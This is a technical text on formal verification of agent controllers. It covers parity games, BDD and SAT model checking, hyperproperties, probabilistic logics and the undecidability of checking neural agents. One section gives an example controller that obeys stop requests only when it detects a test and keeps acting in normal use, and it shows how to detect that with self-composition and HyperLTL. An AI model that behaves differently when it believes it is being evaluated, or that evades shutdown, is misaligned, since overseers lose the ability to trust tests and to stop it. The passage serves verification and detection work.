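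The preprint *Attractors Is All You Need* (van der Heijden, 2025) presents an algorithm for parity games with running time $O(n^2(n+m))$. If correct, it would settle whether these games can be solved in polynomial time. Its main tool is an attractor, a set of positions from which one player can force the play into a chosen target. The algorithm repeatedly finds a smallest region that one player can win without leaving it, removes the region, and continues with the rest.

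Specialists do not seem to have accepted van der Heijden's proof. Almost a year later, Soleymani and Farina still describe parity games as having known quasipolynomial algorithms, and Dorfman and Zwick also refer only to quasipolynomial time. Neither paper refutes the proof, but for now it is safer to regard the question as open.

### Costs for each logic

The table compares the worst-case complexity of the check for the logics introduced earlier. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems a computer can solve using polynomial memory, and are at least as hard as NP-complete ones.

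| Logic | Model checking | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | polynomial (controller size times formula length) | exponential |
| CTL\* | PSPACE-complete | doubly exponential |
| Mu-calculus | quasipolynomial | exponential |
| MSO | non-elementary | non-elementary |

For CTL and CTL\*, the last column also gives the complexity of module checking. For MSO, the two columns are the same because a formula can quantify over sets. Even a one-state controller has the full binary tree as its behaviour tree, so checking MSO formulas on it means deciding all of S2S.

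Checking CTL\* takes more computation than checking the mu-calculus, even though CTL\* can express less. This is because the computation is measured relative to the length of the formula, and CTL\* can state some properties much more briefly. Only the formula makes CTL\* checking expensive in computation, so for a fixed formula, the time grows in proportion to the size of the controller.

### State explosion

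A check whose running time is proportional to the number of states can still take far too long. Designers usually write a program with variables rather than a transition table, and every combination of the variables' values is a separate state. A program with 40 yes/no variables can have $2^{40}$ states, about 1.1 trillion. A tool that examined a million states per second would need almost 13 days to check them all. With 80 variables, it would need about 38 billion years.

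This growth is called state explosion. A model of the surroundings makes it worse, because the state counts multiply. For example, adding a counter for up to two dropped stop requests to the model of G's network tripled the number of possible combinations. Even CTL model checking is PSPACE-complete if we measure input size by the length of the program instead of the number of states.

Symbolic methods store a set of states as a formula or diagram instead of listing its members. For example, the set of all states in which the first variable is true contains half a trillion states, but a single test of that variable describes it. The most common form is the binary decision diagram (BDD), a flowchart that tests the variables in a fixed order, ends in "yes" or "no", and stores identical parts only once.

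A symbolic tool computes EF halt by starting with the diagram of all halt states. It builds the diagram of all states with a transition into that set, merges the two, and repeats until nothing changes. The rounds are the same as in the mu-calculus computation for G, but each round handles all states at once. In 1990 Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke, Kenneth McMillan and colleagues used this method on systems with more than $10^{20}$ states.

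The size of a BDD depends heavily on the order of the variables. For example, the set of states in which the first 20 of 40 variables have the same values as the last 20 needs about 60 nodes if each variable is next to its match in the order. If all of the first 20 come before the last 20, the diagram needs more than a million nodes, because each combination of the first 20 values needs its own node. For some sets, every order produces a very large diagram, so in many cases symbolic methods only postpone the state explosion.

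Another approach is to write a formula that is true when the controller reaches a forbidden output within its first $k$ steps, and give it to a SAT solver, a program for problems like 3-SAT. Any solution describes a path to a forbidden output. This is a fast way to find violations of AG $\neg$bad. It does not work directly for AG EF halt, because one finite path cannot show that every continuation fails to halt.

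Most SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. Whenever a partial choice of values leads to a contradiction, the solver adds a clause that prevents it from repeating the mistake elsewhere. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm that refuted ETH will never beat this technique.

### Tools

nuXmv, a model checker developed at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Italy, combines both approaches. It checks CTL formulas with BDDs and also offers several methods based on SAT solvers. To check G, an engineer would declare a variable with the values s, w and h, write down the transitions, and enter the formula AG EF halt. For B, the tool would report a path into state l, without the loops there that prevent a halt.

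For MSO itself, the best-known tool is MONA, which researchers at Aarhus University began developing in the 1990s. It decides the weak theory, in which set quantifiers range only over finite sets. The automata for this theory run on finite trees and can work from the leaves to the root. Unlike automata on infinite trees, they always have deterministic versions, which MONA can complement by swapping accepting and rejecting states.

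After each projection, MONA has to make the automaton deterministic again, which can turn $n$ states into $2^n$, so the worst case is still non-elementary. MONA limits this growth by minimizing every intermediate automaton and storing the transitions in BDDs. The automata stay manageable for many practical formulas, but a slightly different formula can exhaust memory.

The weak theory covers the halt property after a small change to the formula for "$y$ lies below $x$". The earlier formula used infinite closed sets. In the new one, $x$ must belong to every finite set that contains $y$ and the parent of each of its members other than the root. The weak logic cannot express some other properties, such as A(FG halt). Rabin proved in 1970 that it can express a property of trees exactly when Büchi tree automata recognise both the property and its negation, and no Büchi tree automaton recognises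 A(FG halt).

Engineers who need the full parity condition can build the acceptance game and pass it to a solver. Oink, the tool that van Dijk describes, implements many of the published algorithms in one program, so that users can compare them on the same games. One of the fastest in practice is Wiesław Zielonka's algorithm from 1998, even though its worst-case time is exponential. It works as follows:

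1. Find the positions with the smallest priority, which benefits one of the players, and compute that player's attractor to them.
2. Remove the attractor and solve the remaining game by the same method.
3. If the other player wins nowhere in the remaining game, the first player wins everywhere.
4. Otherwise, compute the other player's attractor to the positions that they win, assign it to them, remove it from the original game and solve what is left.

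The worst case is exponential because the method can call itself twice at each level. In many games from verification, the attractors remove large parts of the game at once, so the method makes few calls.

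## Properties that tree automata cannot express

Some requirements on an agent cannot be written in MSO, so no tree automaton recognises them. They compare different branches of the tree, involve probabilities, or limit a delay without specifying the limit. An engineer can often still check a given finite-state controller against such a requirement, but must use a different logic.

### Comparing two branches

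Suppose an agent should act the same whether or not someone is testing it. This requirement matters in practice because recent language models show signs of recognising evaluations. A violation consists of two paths with the same operator requests on which the agent's outputs differ at some step, so no single path can violate the requirement. A property that relates several paths in this way is called a hyperproperty.

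Controller D violates this requirement by behaving like G in tests and like B in normal use. It has B's four states, and each input has a second bit that marks a test. If a stop request arrives at the first step, D moves to w when this bit is on and to l when it is off. Otherwise it ignores the bit and moves as B does. If the operator sends two requests at the start, D halts in a test but keeps acting in normal use.

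Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, defined HyperLTL, which extends LTL with variables for traces. With $r$ for the stop request and $out$ for the output, the requirement becomes

$$\forall\pi\,\forall\pi'\;\big(\mathsf{G}\,(r_\pi = r_{\pi'}) \to \mathsf{G}\,(out_\pi = out_{\pi'})\big).$$

Any two traces with the same requests must have the same outputs, even if their test markers differ. Security researchers use a formula of this form to express noninterference, the requirement that secret inputs not affect public outputs.

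CTL\* also has quantifiers over paths, but Clarkson and colleagues point out that each new quantifier replaces the previous path. In AA$\,\varphi$, for example, $\varphi$ describes only the second path. MSO can refer to two paths at once, since each path is a set of nodes, but it cannot express that a node on one path is at the same depth as a node on the other.

To prove that no MSO formula expresses the requirement, consider controllers whose only input is the test marker. Such a controller meets the requirement exactly when all nodes at the same depth of its tree have the same label. Suppose a tree automaton with $n$ states recognised this property.

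1. Pick $n^2+1$ different output sequences that begin with "act". For each sequence, form the tree in which every node at a given depth has the output that the sequence gives for that depth. The automaton accepts all these trees.
2. In an accepting run, the transition at the root assigns a pair of states to the two children. There are only $n^2$ pairs, so the runs on two of the trees start with the same pair.
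3. Build a new tree with "act" at the root, the subtree at child 0 from one of these two trees and the subtree at child 1 from the other. The matching halves of the two runs form an accepting run on it. But the two sequences differ somewhere, so the new tree has different labels at the same depth.

The automaton therefore accepts a tree that it should reject. If all the sequences eventually repeat, the trees are regular, so the argument also holds when we consider only finite-state controllers.

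Alur, Černý and Zdancewic (2006) proved in *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement* that the mu-calculus cannot express secrecy. In their definition, a fact is secret if, for every run of interest, some other run looks the same to an observer but differs on that fact. If the observer can only count steps, then every depth below the root must have a node where the fact is true and a node where it is false. Tree automata cannot check this condition, so the mu-calculus cannot express it.

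An engineer can still check D by running two copies of it side by side, a method called self-composition. Both copies receive the same stop requests, but each has its own test marker. The requirement becomes AG same, where "same" means that the two outputs agree. This is an ordinary safety property of the combined system, which has at most 16 states, so MSO can express it on that system's tree even though it cannot express the requirement on D's own tree. If only one copy has its marker on when a request arrives at the first step, the pair moves from (s, s) to (w, l). A second request leads to (h, l), where the outputs differ.

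Self-composition may fail when a property requires a matching path to exist. For example, suppose an outsider who sees only the outputs must not be able to tell whether a test is under way. Then every path in a test needs a path outside tests with the same outputs, and vice versa. Alur, Černý and Zdancewic note that no mu-calculus formula can express the general form of noninterference, even on the self-composed system.

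HyperLTL can express such requirements, and an algorithm can check them on any finite system. *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2021) describes the method. It builds an automaton that reads several traces at once, then removes the trace variables one at a time by restricting each to traces of the controller and projecting it away. As in Rabin's construction, each switch between "for all" and "there is" adds a complementation, and so another exponential blowup.

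Without such switches, the check scales well with the number of controller states. With one switch, it is PSPACE-hard. Clarkson and colleagues' 2014 prototype took about ten seconds on systems with up to ten states. The later tool MCHyper avoids complementation by treating "for every trace there is another" as a game in which one player reveals the given trace step by step and the other builds the matching one. If the second player has a winning strategy, the property holds. It may also hold without one, because the right match may depend on later steps of the given trace.

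Alur, Černý and Chaudhuri, in *Model Checking on Trees with Path Equivalences*, instead add edges to the tree between all nodes that a given observer cannot tell apart. Their example is a program that plays Battleship and stores each row of its grid as a list. It answers immediately if a row is empty but searches the list if the row contains a ship, so an opponent who times the answer can also learn whether the row is empty. With the extra edges, a formula in a logic similar to CTL can forbid this leak. Checking a finite system is PSPACE-complete if the formula does not move from one observer's edges to another's, but it is undecidable for the corresponding extension of the full mu-calculus.

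### The equal-depth predicate

An observer who notices only the passing of time cannot distinguish any two nodes at the same depth, so the edges for this observer define the predicate $E(x, y)$, "$x$ and $y$ are at the same depth". MSO cannot express this predicate, and adding it makes MSO undecidable.

This is because $E$ turns part of the binary tree into a grid on which a formula can describe a computation. Let the node $0^i1^j$ represent cell $j$ of a Turing machine's tape after $i$ steps. The next cell on the tape is this node's child on input 1. The same cell one step later is $0^{i+1}1^j$, which is at the same depth as that child, so a formula can use $E$ to identify it. Set quantifiers can then assign a symbol to each point of the grid, and the formula can require each symbol to follow from those in the neighbouring cells one step earlier. An algorithm that decided such formulas would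 solve the halting problem.

This argument uses only the bare binary tree, so for MSO with $E$, even checking a one-state controller is undecidable. The check becomes decidable again if set quantifiers range only over paths. A path has only one node at each depth, so it cannot fill a grid.

Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *The Hierarchy of Hyperlogics*, compare several logics between these extremes:

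| Logic | What it adds | Checking a finite controller | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperLTL | several traces at once | decidable | undecidable |
| HyperQPTL | marks on time steps, shared by all traces | decidable | undecidable |
| HyperCTL\* | several paths, which may branch off at any point | decidable | undecidable |
| MPL[E] | $E$, with set quantifiers over paths only | decidable | undecidable |
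| MSO[E] | $E$, with quantifiers over all sets of nodes | undecidable | undecidable |

HyperCTL\* contains both HyperLTL and CTL\*, so it can combine comparisons between executions with branching. For example, it can express that an observer may learn which way the agent turned at one step but not at the next.

Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues show in *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL\* is Even Harder* (2023) that no algorithm could decide satisfiability for HyperLTL, even if it could look up the truth of every sentence of ordinary arithmetic, and that the problem is harder still for HyperCTL\*. Coenen and colleagues prove that satisfiability is decidable for formulas of either logic in which every "there is" comes before every "for all". The requirement that D violates contains only "for all", so its satisfiability is decidable.

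### Probabilities

Many controllers, including those of Hudák and colleagues, choose outputs or next states at random. For such a controller, "the agent halts on every path" is often too strict a requirement and "the agent can halt" too weak. A designer may instead want the agent to halt with probability at least 0.98.

For example, let controller R work like G, except that when it receives a stop request in state w, it halts with probability 0.9, stays in w with probability 0.09, and locks itself in l with probability 0.01. If the operator sends a request at every step, R is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. AG EF halt is false for R because R can reach l, but this result doesn't show how likely R is to reach l.

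Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson described in 1994, replaces CTL's A and E with a condition on the probability of a set of paths. Researchers also use it to state safety properties of language-model plans, according to a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. For R, the requirement is $P(\mathsf{F}\,halt) \geq 0.98$. Let $x$ be the probability of ever halting from w. A request leads to h at once, back to w or to l, so

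$$x = 0.9 + 0.09\,x + 0.01 \cdot 0, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x = \frac{0.9}{0.91} \approx 0.989.$$

State s leads to w with certainty, so the two states have the same probability. R meets the requirement, but would fail it if 0.99 replaced 0.98.

In general, the check works from the innermost part of the formula outwards and solves one linear equation per state for each "until". This takes polynomial time for a finite Markov chain. If the operator's behaviour is not fixed, the check finds the lowest or highest probability over all ways of choosing the inputs, which also takes polynomial time.

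No algorithm, however, can decide whether a PCTL formula is satisfiable, meaning true of some Markov chain. The question was open for more than 30 years until *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (2024) proved this both for finite chains and for chains in general. Chodil and Kučera (2025), in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, proved that it holds even if the only temporal operators are F and G. As with HyperLTL, even an algorithm that could look up every truth of arithmetic could not solve the problem for chains in general.

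In their proof, Chodil and Kučera construct a formula that describes the run of a two-counter machine, a program whose memory consists of two whole numbers. Such machines can simulate any computer. The formula encodes each number as a pair of probabilities, or a point in the plane. The difficulty is that PCTL cannot detect when a state is replaced by a random choice among several others whose probabilities average to the same values. They therefore place the encoded numbers at the corners of a convex shape and prevent the new states from using points outside it. A corner is not an average of other points in the shape, so the replacement no longer works.

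This result depends on the probability thresholds. If formulas can compare probabilities only with 0 and 1, satisfiability is decidable in exponential time.

PCTL also has no counterpart to Rabin's basis theorem. Some PCTL formulas are true only of infinite Markov chains, so a designer may be unable to meet a satisfiable specification with a finite-state controller.

A property that has probability 1 can still fail on some paths. If R never locked itself, and instead halted on each request with probability 0.9 and otherwise kept working, it would halt with probability 1, but there would still be a path on which it works forever. Doyen and Guha (2026), in *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games*, study specifications in which one condition must hold on every path and another with probability 1. Satisfying both may require unlimited memory, even if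 each condition is simple.

In a similar example, an agent must save its work infinitely often on every path but, with probability 1, use an expensive backup only finitely often. The ordinary save fails half the time. In round $n$, the agent can try the ordinary save up to $n$ times and use the backup if every attempt fails, which happens with probability $2^{-n}$. Every round then ends with a save, and because these probabilities have a finite sum, the agent almost surely uses the backup only finitely often. But the agent has to count the rounds, because with a fixed limit on the number of attempts it would almost surely need the backup infinitely often.

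The probability that a finite system satisfies a single parity condition is still computable when an adversary controls some of the inputs. *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (Phalakarn and Hasuo, 2026) gives an algorithm that repeatedly tightens a lower and an upper bound on this probability. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for this problem or for ordinary parity games.

### Adding probability to MSO

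Rabin's theorem directly implies that satisfiability is decidable for LTL, CTL\* and the mu-calculus, so Henryk Michalewski and Matteo Mio asked whether the theorem has a probabilistic version. They could not allow probability thresholds such as 0.5, because a formula could then express that a given probabilistic automaton accepts some sequence with probability at least 0.5, and whether this holds is undecidable. They therefore added only the quantifier $\nabla\pi$, "for almost every path $\pi$", where a fair coin flip determines each input.

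Bojańczyk, Kelmendi and Skrzypczak (2019), in *MSO+∇ is undecidable*, proved that no algorithm decides this logic either. *Monadic Second-Order Logic with Path-Measure Quantifier is Undecidable* (2019) contains an independent proof. Both results concern the bare binary tree, so no algorithm can check arbitrary formulas of the logic, even on a one-state controller.

One of their examples shows how much the new quantifier adds. For every $n \geq 2$ and every node at depth $n$, the node reached by following $n$ zeros is labeled "halt". All other nodes are labeled "act". AG EF halt is true of this tree, since every node has a halt node below it. But a random path reaches one of the halt nodes for a given $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$, so the probability that it ever reaches a halt node is at most $\tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = \tfrac12$.

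A finite-state controller that satisfies AG EF halt will almost surely halt on random inputs. The formula "AG EF halt, but a random path has a positive probability of never halting" is satisfiable, but therefore not by any regular tree.

In this tree, a random path has a positive probability of never reaching a halt node only because the distance to the next one keeps growing. If that distance were bounded, the path would almost surely reach a halt node. A formula with $\nabla$ can therefore test whether a collection of distances is bounded, and Bojańczyk, Kelmendi and Skrzypczak use this test to describe a two-counter machine.

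The logic becomes decidable if its set quantifiers range only over finite sets. This weaker version can still be used to decide satisfiability for the probabilistic form of CTL\* that uses only the probabilities 0 and 1.

### Bounds without a number

An engineer may want the agent to obey every stop request within some fixed number of steps, but not know that number in advance. MSO can express this requirement for 10 steps or for 1,000, but not for an unspecified number $N$ that is the same for all requests. The logic MSO+U extends MSO with a quantifier $\mathsf{U}X.\,\varphi(X)$, which means that $\varphi$ is true of arbitrarily large finite sets $X$. If $\varphi(X)$ means that $X$ is a stretch of steps during which a request is waiting, then $\neg\mathsf{U}X.\,\varphi(X)$ means that the delays have a common limit.

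The new quantifier is unnecessary for a finite-state controller that must respond whatever inputs arrive. If the controller has $n$ states and a request waits for $n$ steps, the controller must visit some state twice during the wait. The inputs between the two visits could then repeat forever, and the controller would never respond to the request. So if the controller eventually responds to every request on every path, it always responds in fewer than $n$ steps.

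This reasoning fails if the designer excludes some paths. With the network that cannot drop requests forever, for example, a persistent operator always halts G, but without a common time limit. HyperQPTL can express the difference. Finkbeiner gives the formula

$$\exists d\,\forall\pi\;\big(\neg d\;\mathsf{U}\;(p_\pi \wedge \mathsf{F}\,d)\big),$$

where the U stands for "until" and $d$ marks a deadline common to all traces. Each trace must reach $p$, here a halt, no later than the first step marked $d$. An engineer can add the assumption about the network as a condition on $\pi$, and the algorithm for HyperQPTL then checks the requirement on the finite model.

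Full MSO+U is undecidable, even without branching. Bojańczyk, Parys and Toruńczyk (2015), in *The MSO+U theory of (N, &lt;) is undecidable*, proved this for the natural numbers in their usual order, which form a single infinite path. The binary tree contains such a path, so checking a one-state controller against arbitrary MSO+U formulas is also undecidable. An earlier proof needed infinite trees and an extra axiom of set theory.

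The quantifier can only distinguish bounded from unbounded, but the 2015 proof uses it to describe a computation with exact numbers. The proof considers groups of blocks whose lengths all grow without limit. A group of three blocks can vary in ways that a group of two cannot reproduce, even if one compares only where the lengths stay bounded. MSO+U can therefore express whether two kinds of group contain the same number of blocks, although it cannot compare the lengths themselves. The proof uses the numbers of blocks as the counters of a two-counter machine.

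*Weak MSO+U with Path Quantifiers over Infinite Trees* (Bojańczyk, 2014) showed that satisfiability for MSO+U is also decidable if the set quantifiers range only over finite sets and paths. An algorithm can therefore decide whether a controller exists that meets a specification in prompt LTL, a version of LTL in which "eventually" can mean within a time limit common to all runs.

Few other extensions of full MSO remain decidable. In *Extensions of ω-Regular Languages* (2020), Bojańczyk, Kelmendi and colleagues proved that adding even one property of infinite sequences that MSO cannot already define makes the logic undecidable if the property has a neutral letter. A neutral letter is a symbol that one can insert or delete anywhere without affecting whether the property holds. An idle step often plays this role in a requirement on agents. Without a neutral letter, the extended logic can stay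 decidable. For example, Calvin Elgot and Rabin showed in 1966 that MSO over the natural numbers stays decidable with a predicate for the square numbers, so a formula may require an agent to report at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on.

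## Controllers with unbounded memory

Plain MSO is decidable for every finite-state controller. If a controller's memory can grow without limit, decidability depends on how the controller can use that memory. All of MSO remains decidable when the memory is a single stack, but when it is two counters, no algorithm can decide even whether the controller ever produces a forbidden output. Idealised recurrent networks and language-model agents with unlimited storage have memory at least as powerful as two counters.

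### One stack

A stack is a list that a controller can read and change only at one end, called the top. The controller can push a new symbol onto the top or pop the top symbol off. An agent that interrupts a task to work on a subtask can keep its unfinished tasks on a stack. The agent's configuration consists of the controller's state and the contents of the stack. If subtasks can nest to any depth, the agent has infinitely many configurations.

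Controller K is a variant of the earlier controller that counted stop requests. It acts until the requests outnumber the request-free steps, then halts for good. Its stack holds one token for each request-free step that no later request has cancelled.

| State | Output | On input 0 | On input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | act | push a token | pop a token, or move to h if the stack is empty |
| h | halt | stay in h | stay in h |

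K's behaviour tree is not regular either, but K satisfies AG EF halt. If K is in state a with a token on the stack, a request removes the token and leaves K in a. If the stack is empty, a request takes K to h. Repeated requests therefore take K from a to h whatever the height of the stack, which is enough to prove that K satisfies the property.

An algorithm can find such facts for any controller with one stack. As long as a symbol remains on the stack, the controller cannot read anything beneath it, so what it can do before popping that symbol does not depend on the rest of the stack. For each symbol and each pair of states $p$ and $q$, the algorithm determines whether the controller can start in $p$ with the symbol on top and be in $q$ just after popping it. The algorithm starts with no such combinations and adds those that follow from the transition table until there are no more to add.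 It always stops because there are only finitely many combinations.

David Muller and Paul Schupp proved in 1985 that all of MSO is decidable on the configurations of a controller with one stack. This follows from Rabin's theorem, because the possible stacks form a tree in which a push leads to a child and a pop to the parent. For K, a stack with $n$ tokens becomes the node $0^n$, and a set of configurations becomes two sets of nodes, $X_a$ and $X_h$, one for each state. Replacing $\exists X$ with $\exists X_a\,\exists X_h$, and "a push leads from $x$ to $y$" with $y = x0$, gives a sentence of S2S.

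The behaviour tree is the unfolding of this graph of configurations, so deciding MSO on the tree takes a further step. This step uses a theorem of Muchnik, who apparently never published a proof. Walukiewicz later proved it with parity automata. The theorem concerns a tree that can be built from any structure and whose nodes are the finite sequences of the structure's elements. Every MSO sentence about this tree can be translated into one about the original structure. Rabin's theorem is the special case of a structure with two elements.

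Kuske explains that a formula can define a graph's unfolding within this larger tree. The nodes of the unfolding are the sequences in which every element has an edge to the next. To check the last step of a sequence ending in $uv$, the formula uses the sibling ending in $uu$, which it identifies with a special predicate that marks the sequences whose last two elements are equal. Siblings are related in the tree as their last elements are in the original graph, so the formula only has to check for an edge from this sibling to the sequence.

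The acceptance game also works for a controller with one stack, although the game then has infinitely many positions. In the 1990s Walukiewicz showed that an algorithm can solve parity games of this kind in exponential time, and that the winner can follow a winning strategy using only a stack as memory.

### Stacks of stacks

Formulas can define a new graph inside a tree with a decidable MSO theory, and the unfolding of this graph also has a decidable MSO theory. Didier Caucal repeated these two steps to obtain a hierarchy of infinite graphs. The higher levels correspond to controllers whose stacks contain other stacks.

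A related result concerns recursion schemes, which are small programs that generate infinite trees. This scheme generates K's behaviour tree:

$$\mathit{Start} = A(H), \qquad A(x) = act\big(A(A(x)),\, x\big), \qquad H = halt(H, H).$$

Here $act(t_0, t_1)$ is a node labelled "act" with the subtree $t_0$ on input 0 and $t_1$ on input 1. The argument $x$ records how K continues after one more uncancelled request. At the start, a request leads to $H$, where K halts forever. A quiet step leads to $A(A(H))$, from which a request leads back to $A(H)$.

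In this scheme, the argument of $A$ is a tree. In a higher-order scheme, arguments can also be functions, functions of functions and so on. Luke Ong proved in 2006 that MSO is decidable on the trees of all such schemes. Checking a mu-calculus formula on a scheme of order $n$ can take time that grows as a tower of $n$ exponentials.

MSO does not remain decidable on graphs that look very different from trees. Kuske cites a theorem by Detlef Seese on classes of graphs in which no node has more than some fixed number of edges. If such a class has a decidable MSO theory, it has bounded tree-width, which means that its graphs can be split into small overlapping pieces arranged like a tree. Large grids cannot be split this way.

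### Two counters

A counter stores a whole number, which the controller can increase by 1, decrease by 1 or test for zero. A single counter is equivalent to a stack with one kind of token, like K's, so MSO remains decidable. With two counters, the configurations are pairs of numbers and form a grid.

Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that two counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine. The parts of the tape to the left and right of the machine's head each behave like a stack. A whole number can represent each stack, with the stack's symbols as its digits. A push multiplies the number by the base and adds a digit, and a pop divides it by the base.

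This requires several numbers, including one for intermediate results, and Minsky stored them all in one counter as exponents of primes. For example, the numbers 2, 1 and 1 become $2^2 \cdot 3^1 \cdot 5^1 = 60$. To add 1 to the first number, the machine doubles the counter by repeatedly subtracting 1 from it and adding 2 to a second counter, until the first is empty and the second contains 120. To subtract 1 from a number, the machine divides by that number's prime in a similar way, and a remainder means the number is already zero.

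A controller with two counters can simulate any program while ignoring all inputs. It can be built to output "act" while the program runs and a forbidden output once the program stops. This controller satisfies AG $\neg$bad exactly when the program never stops. An algorithm that decided AG $\neg$bad for all such controllers would therefore solve the halting problem.

### A stack inside a recurrent network

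A single number in a recurrent network's hidden state can serve as a stack or counter if it can have any number of digits. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag used this idea to show that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines.

Their neurons compute a weighted sum $v$ and clip it to the range from 0 to 1. The clipped value is $c(v)$, so $c(-0.7) = 0$, $c(0.4) = 0.4$ and $c(1.1) = 1$. A number $q$ encodes a stack of bits with one digit per bit, using 1 for bit 0 and 3 for bit 1. Siegelmann and Sontag wrote $q$ in base 4, but the method is easier to follow in decimal, where 0.31 represents a stack with bit 1 on top of bit 0.

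| Operation | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Push bit $b$ | $(q + 2b + 1)/10$ | pushing 0 onto 0.31 gives 0.131 |
| Read the top bit | $c(10q - 2)$ | 0.131 gives $c(-0.69) = 0$, and 0.31 gives $c(1.1) = 1$ |
| Test for an empty stack | $c(10q)$ | 0 if the stack is empty, otherwise 1 |
| Pop top bit $b$ | $10q - (2b + 1)$ | popping 0 from 0.131 gives 0.31 |

The digits 1 and 3 leave a gap between the values of stacks with 0 on top, which are below 0.14, and those of stacks with 1 on top, which are at least 0.3. Without such a gap, two almost equal numbers could represent stacks with different top bits, and a neuron could not reliably distinguish them because its output changes continuously.

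The network must also select operations according to the state of the Turing machine. It can compute the results of all the operations and set the unneeded ones to 0. For any result $x$ between 0 and 1, let $s$ be 1 in the right state and 0 otherwise. Then $c(x + s - 1)$ equals $x$ when $s$ is 1 and 0 when $s$ is 0. With one stack for each side of the tape, these operations are enough to simulate the whole machine.

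*Turing computability with neural nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) gave the first version of the proof, which used fewer than 100,000 neurons to simulate a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program. The network stored numbers in unary, which made it exponentially slower than the machine it simulated. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann, 1992) describes a later version that needs only about 1,000 neurons and takes time proportional to the Turing machine's. By 1995, 886 neurons were enough, with one network step for each machine step.

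Most current networks use the ReLU function instead, which replaces negative numbers with 0 but has no upper limit. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) adapts the result to such networks. Since $c(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}(v) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v - 1)$, two ReLU neurons can replace each clipped one. For every Turing machine, the paper constructs a network with two designated neurons. These neurons have equal values at every step, except that if the machine halts after $T$ steps, their values differ by 1 at step $T$.

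Chen and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can decide whether two recurrent networks assign the same probabilities to all strings, or whether a smaller network could replace a given one. A developer who replaces a recurrent network with a simpler controller therefore cannot rely on a general test to check that the two are equivalent.

These results depend on neurons with infinitely many possible values. Šíma's *Analog Neuron Hierarchy* explains that networks whose neurons can only be 0 or 1 are equivalent to finite automata. Adding one neuron with fractional values makes such networks strictly more powerful, and so does adding a second.

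### The undecidability theorem for neural agents

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) applies this to agents that act in an environment. Its model allows several agents, each controlled by a network that may have a hidden state. An agent may see only part of the environment, and an action may have more than one possible outcome. The properties are LTL formulas built from inequalities, such as "the pole's angle is always below 5 degrees".

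They prove that no algorithm can decide all such properties. The proof needs only one agent and a trivial environment:

1. The environment's state is a list of $n$ real numbers, and the agent sees all of them.
2. The agent's action is also a list of $n$ real numbers, and it becomes the environment's next state.
3. The agent's policy is a recurrent network that simulates a Turing machine.
4. The property is F$(a_1 > c)$, where $a_1$ is the first number in the action and $c$ is a threshold between 0 and 1.

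For the last step, Hosseini and colleagues cite a theorem by Chen and colleagues on a different question, whether a network assigns any string a probability above $c$. The result about the two designated neurons is more direct. If $a_1$ is the difference between their values, then $a_1$ exceeds $c$ at some step exactly when the Turing machine halts, so an algorithm that decides F$(a_1 > c)$ would solve the halting problem.

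Properties with a deadline remain decidable. To check what can happen within $k$ steps, one can encode $k$ copies of the network and the environment as linear inequalities, with yes/no variables that record which ReLU neurons are active. The number of variables grows in proportion to $k$. Standard optimisation software can determine whether the inequalities have a solution, although this may take a very long time. The method requires both the network and the environment to be piecewise linear, or at least to have piecewise linear approximations.

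### An error in an earlier proof

In a footnote, Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge a similar theorem for agents without memory but point out an error in its proof. The theorem, from *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021), is that no algorithm can decide properties of the form AF $\varphi$ for feed-forward agents, even if the environment is deterministic. Akintunde and colleagues had already announced the undecidability of such reachability properties in a 2020 conference paper.

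Because the agent has no memory, the proof stores the Turing machine's configuration in the environment. The environment's state consists of the machine's state, the symbol under its head, and one decimal number for each side of the tape. Each digit after the decimal point is a tape symbol (0, 1 or 2), and the first is the symbol nearest the head. Suppose the left side is 0.12, the head reads 1, the right side is 0.201, and the machine writes 2 and moves right. The new left side is $(2 + 0.12)/10 = 0.212$. The head now reads 2, the first digit of the old right side, and the new right side is $10 \cdot 0.201 - 2 = 0.01$.

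The proof gives two ways to carry out this step. In the first, the environment computes it and the agent does nothing useful. In the second, the network computes it and the environment returns the result as the next observation, which is the same loop between agent and environment as in the 2025 construction.

To find the first digit, the proof multiplies the number by 10 and rounds down, so 0.201 becomes 2.01 and then 2. Akintunde and colleagues present a ReLU network that is supposed to round down any number from 0 up to but not including 3. As the footnote correctly states, this is impossible, because rounding down jumps at each whole number and a ReLU network always computes a continuous function.

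However, the theorem only needs a network that works for some of the numbers in this range. Since the digits are 0, 1 and 2, the number to round, $x$, always lies between 0 and 0.23, between 1 and 1.23, or between 2 and 2.23. The continuous function $c(3x - 1) + c(3x - 4)$ gives the correct digit in all three ranges, and a ReLU network can compute it. The gaps between the ranges serve the same purpose as those in Siegelmann and Sontag's encoding. The error therefore seems repairable, and the theorem should still hold.

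### Branching-time properties

The 2025 theorem is about LTL, but the system constructed in its proof has only one possible future, so "on every path" and "on some path" mean the same thing. F$(a_1 > c)$, AF$(a_1 > c)$ and EF$(a_1 > c)$ are therefore equivalent, which makes CTL undecidable for these agents too, along with the more expressive CTL\*, mu-calculus and MSO. Akintunde and colleagues draw the same conclusion about CTL from their own theorem.

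The halt property is also undecidable. A recurrent controller can ignore its inputs, simulate a Turing machine while it acts, and halt permanently when the machine stops. All paths of its behaviour tree then carry the same labels, so AG EF halt is true exactly when the machine stops.

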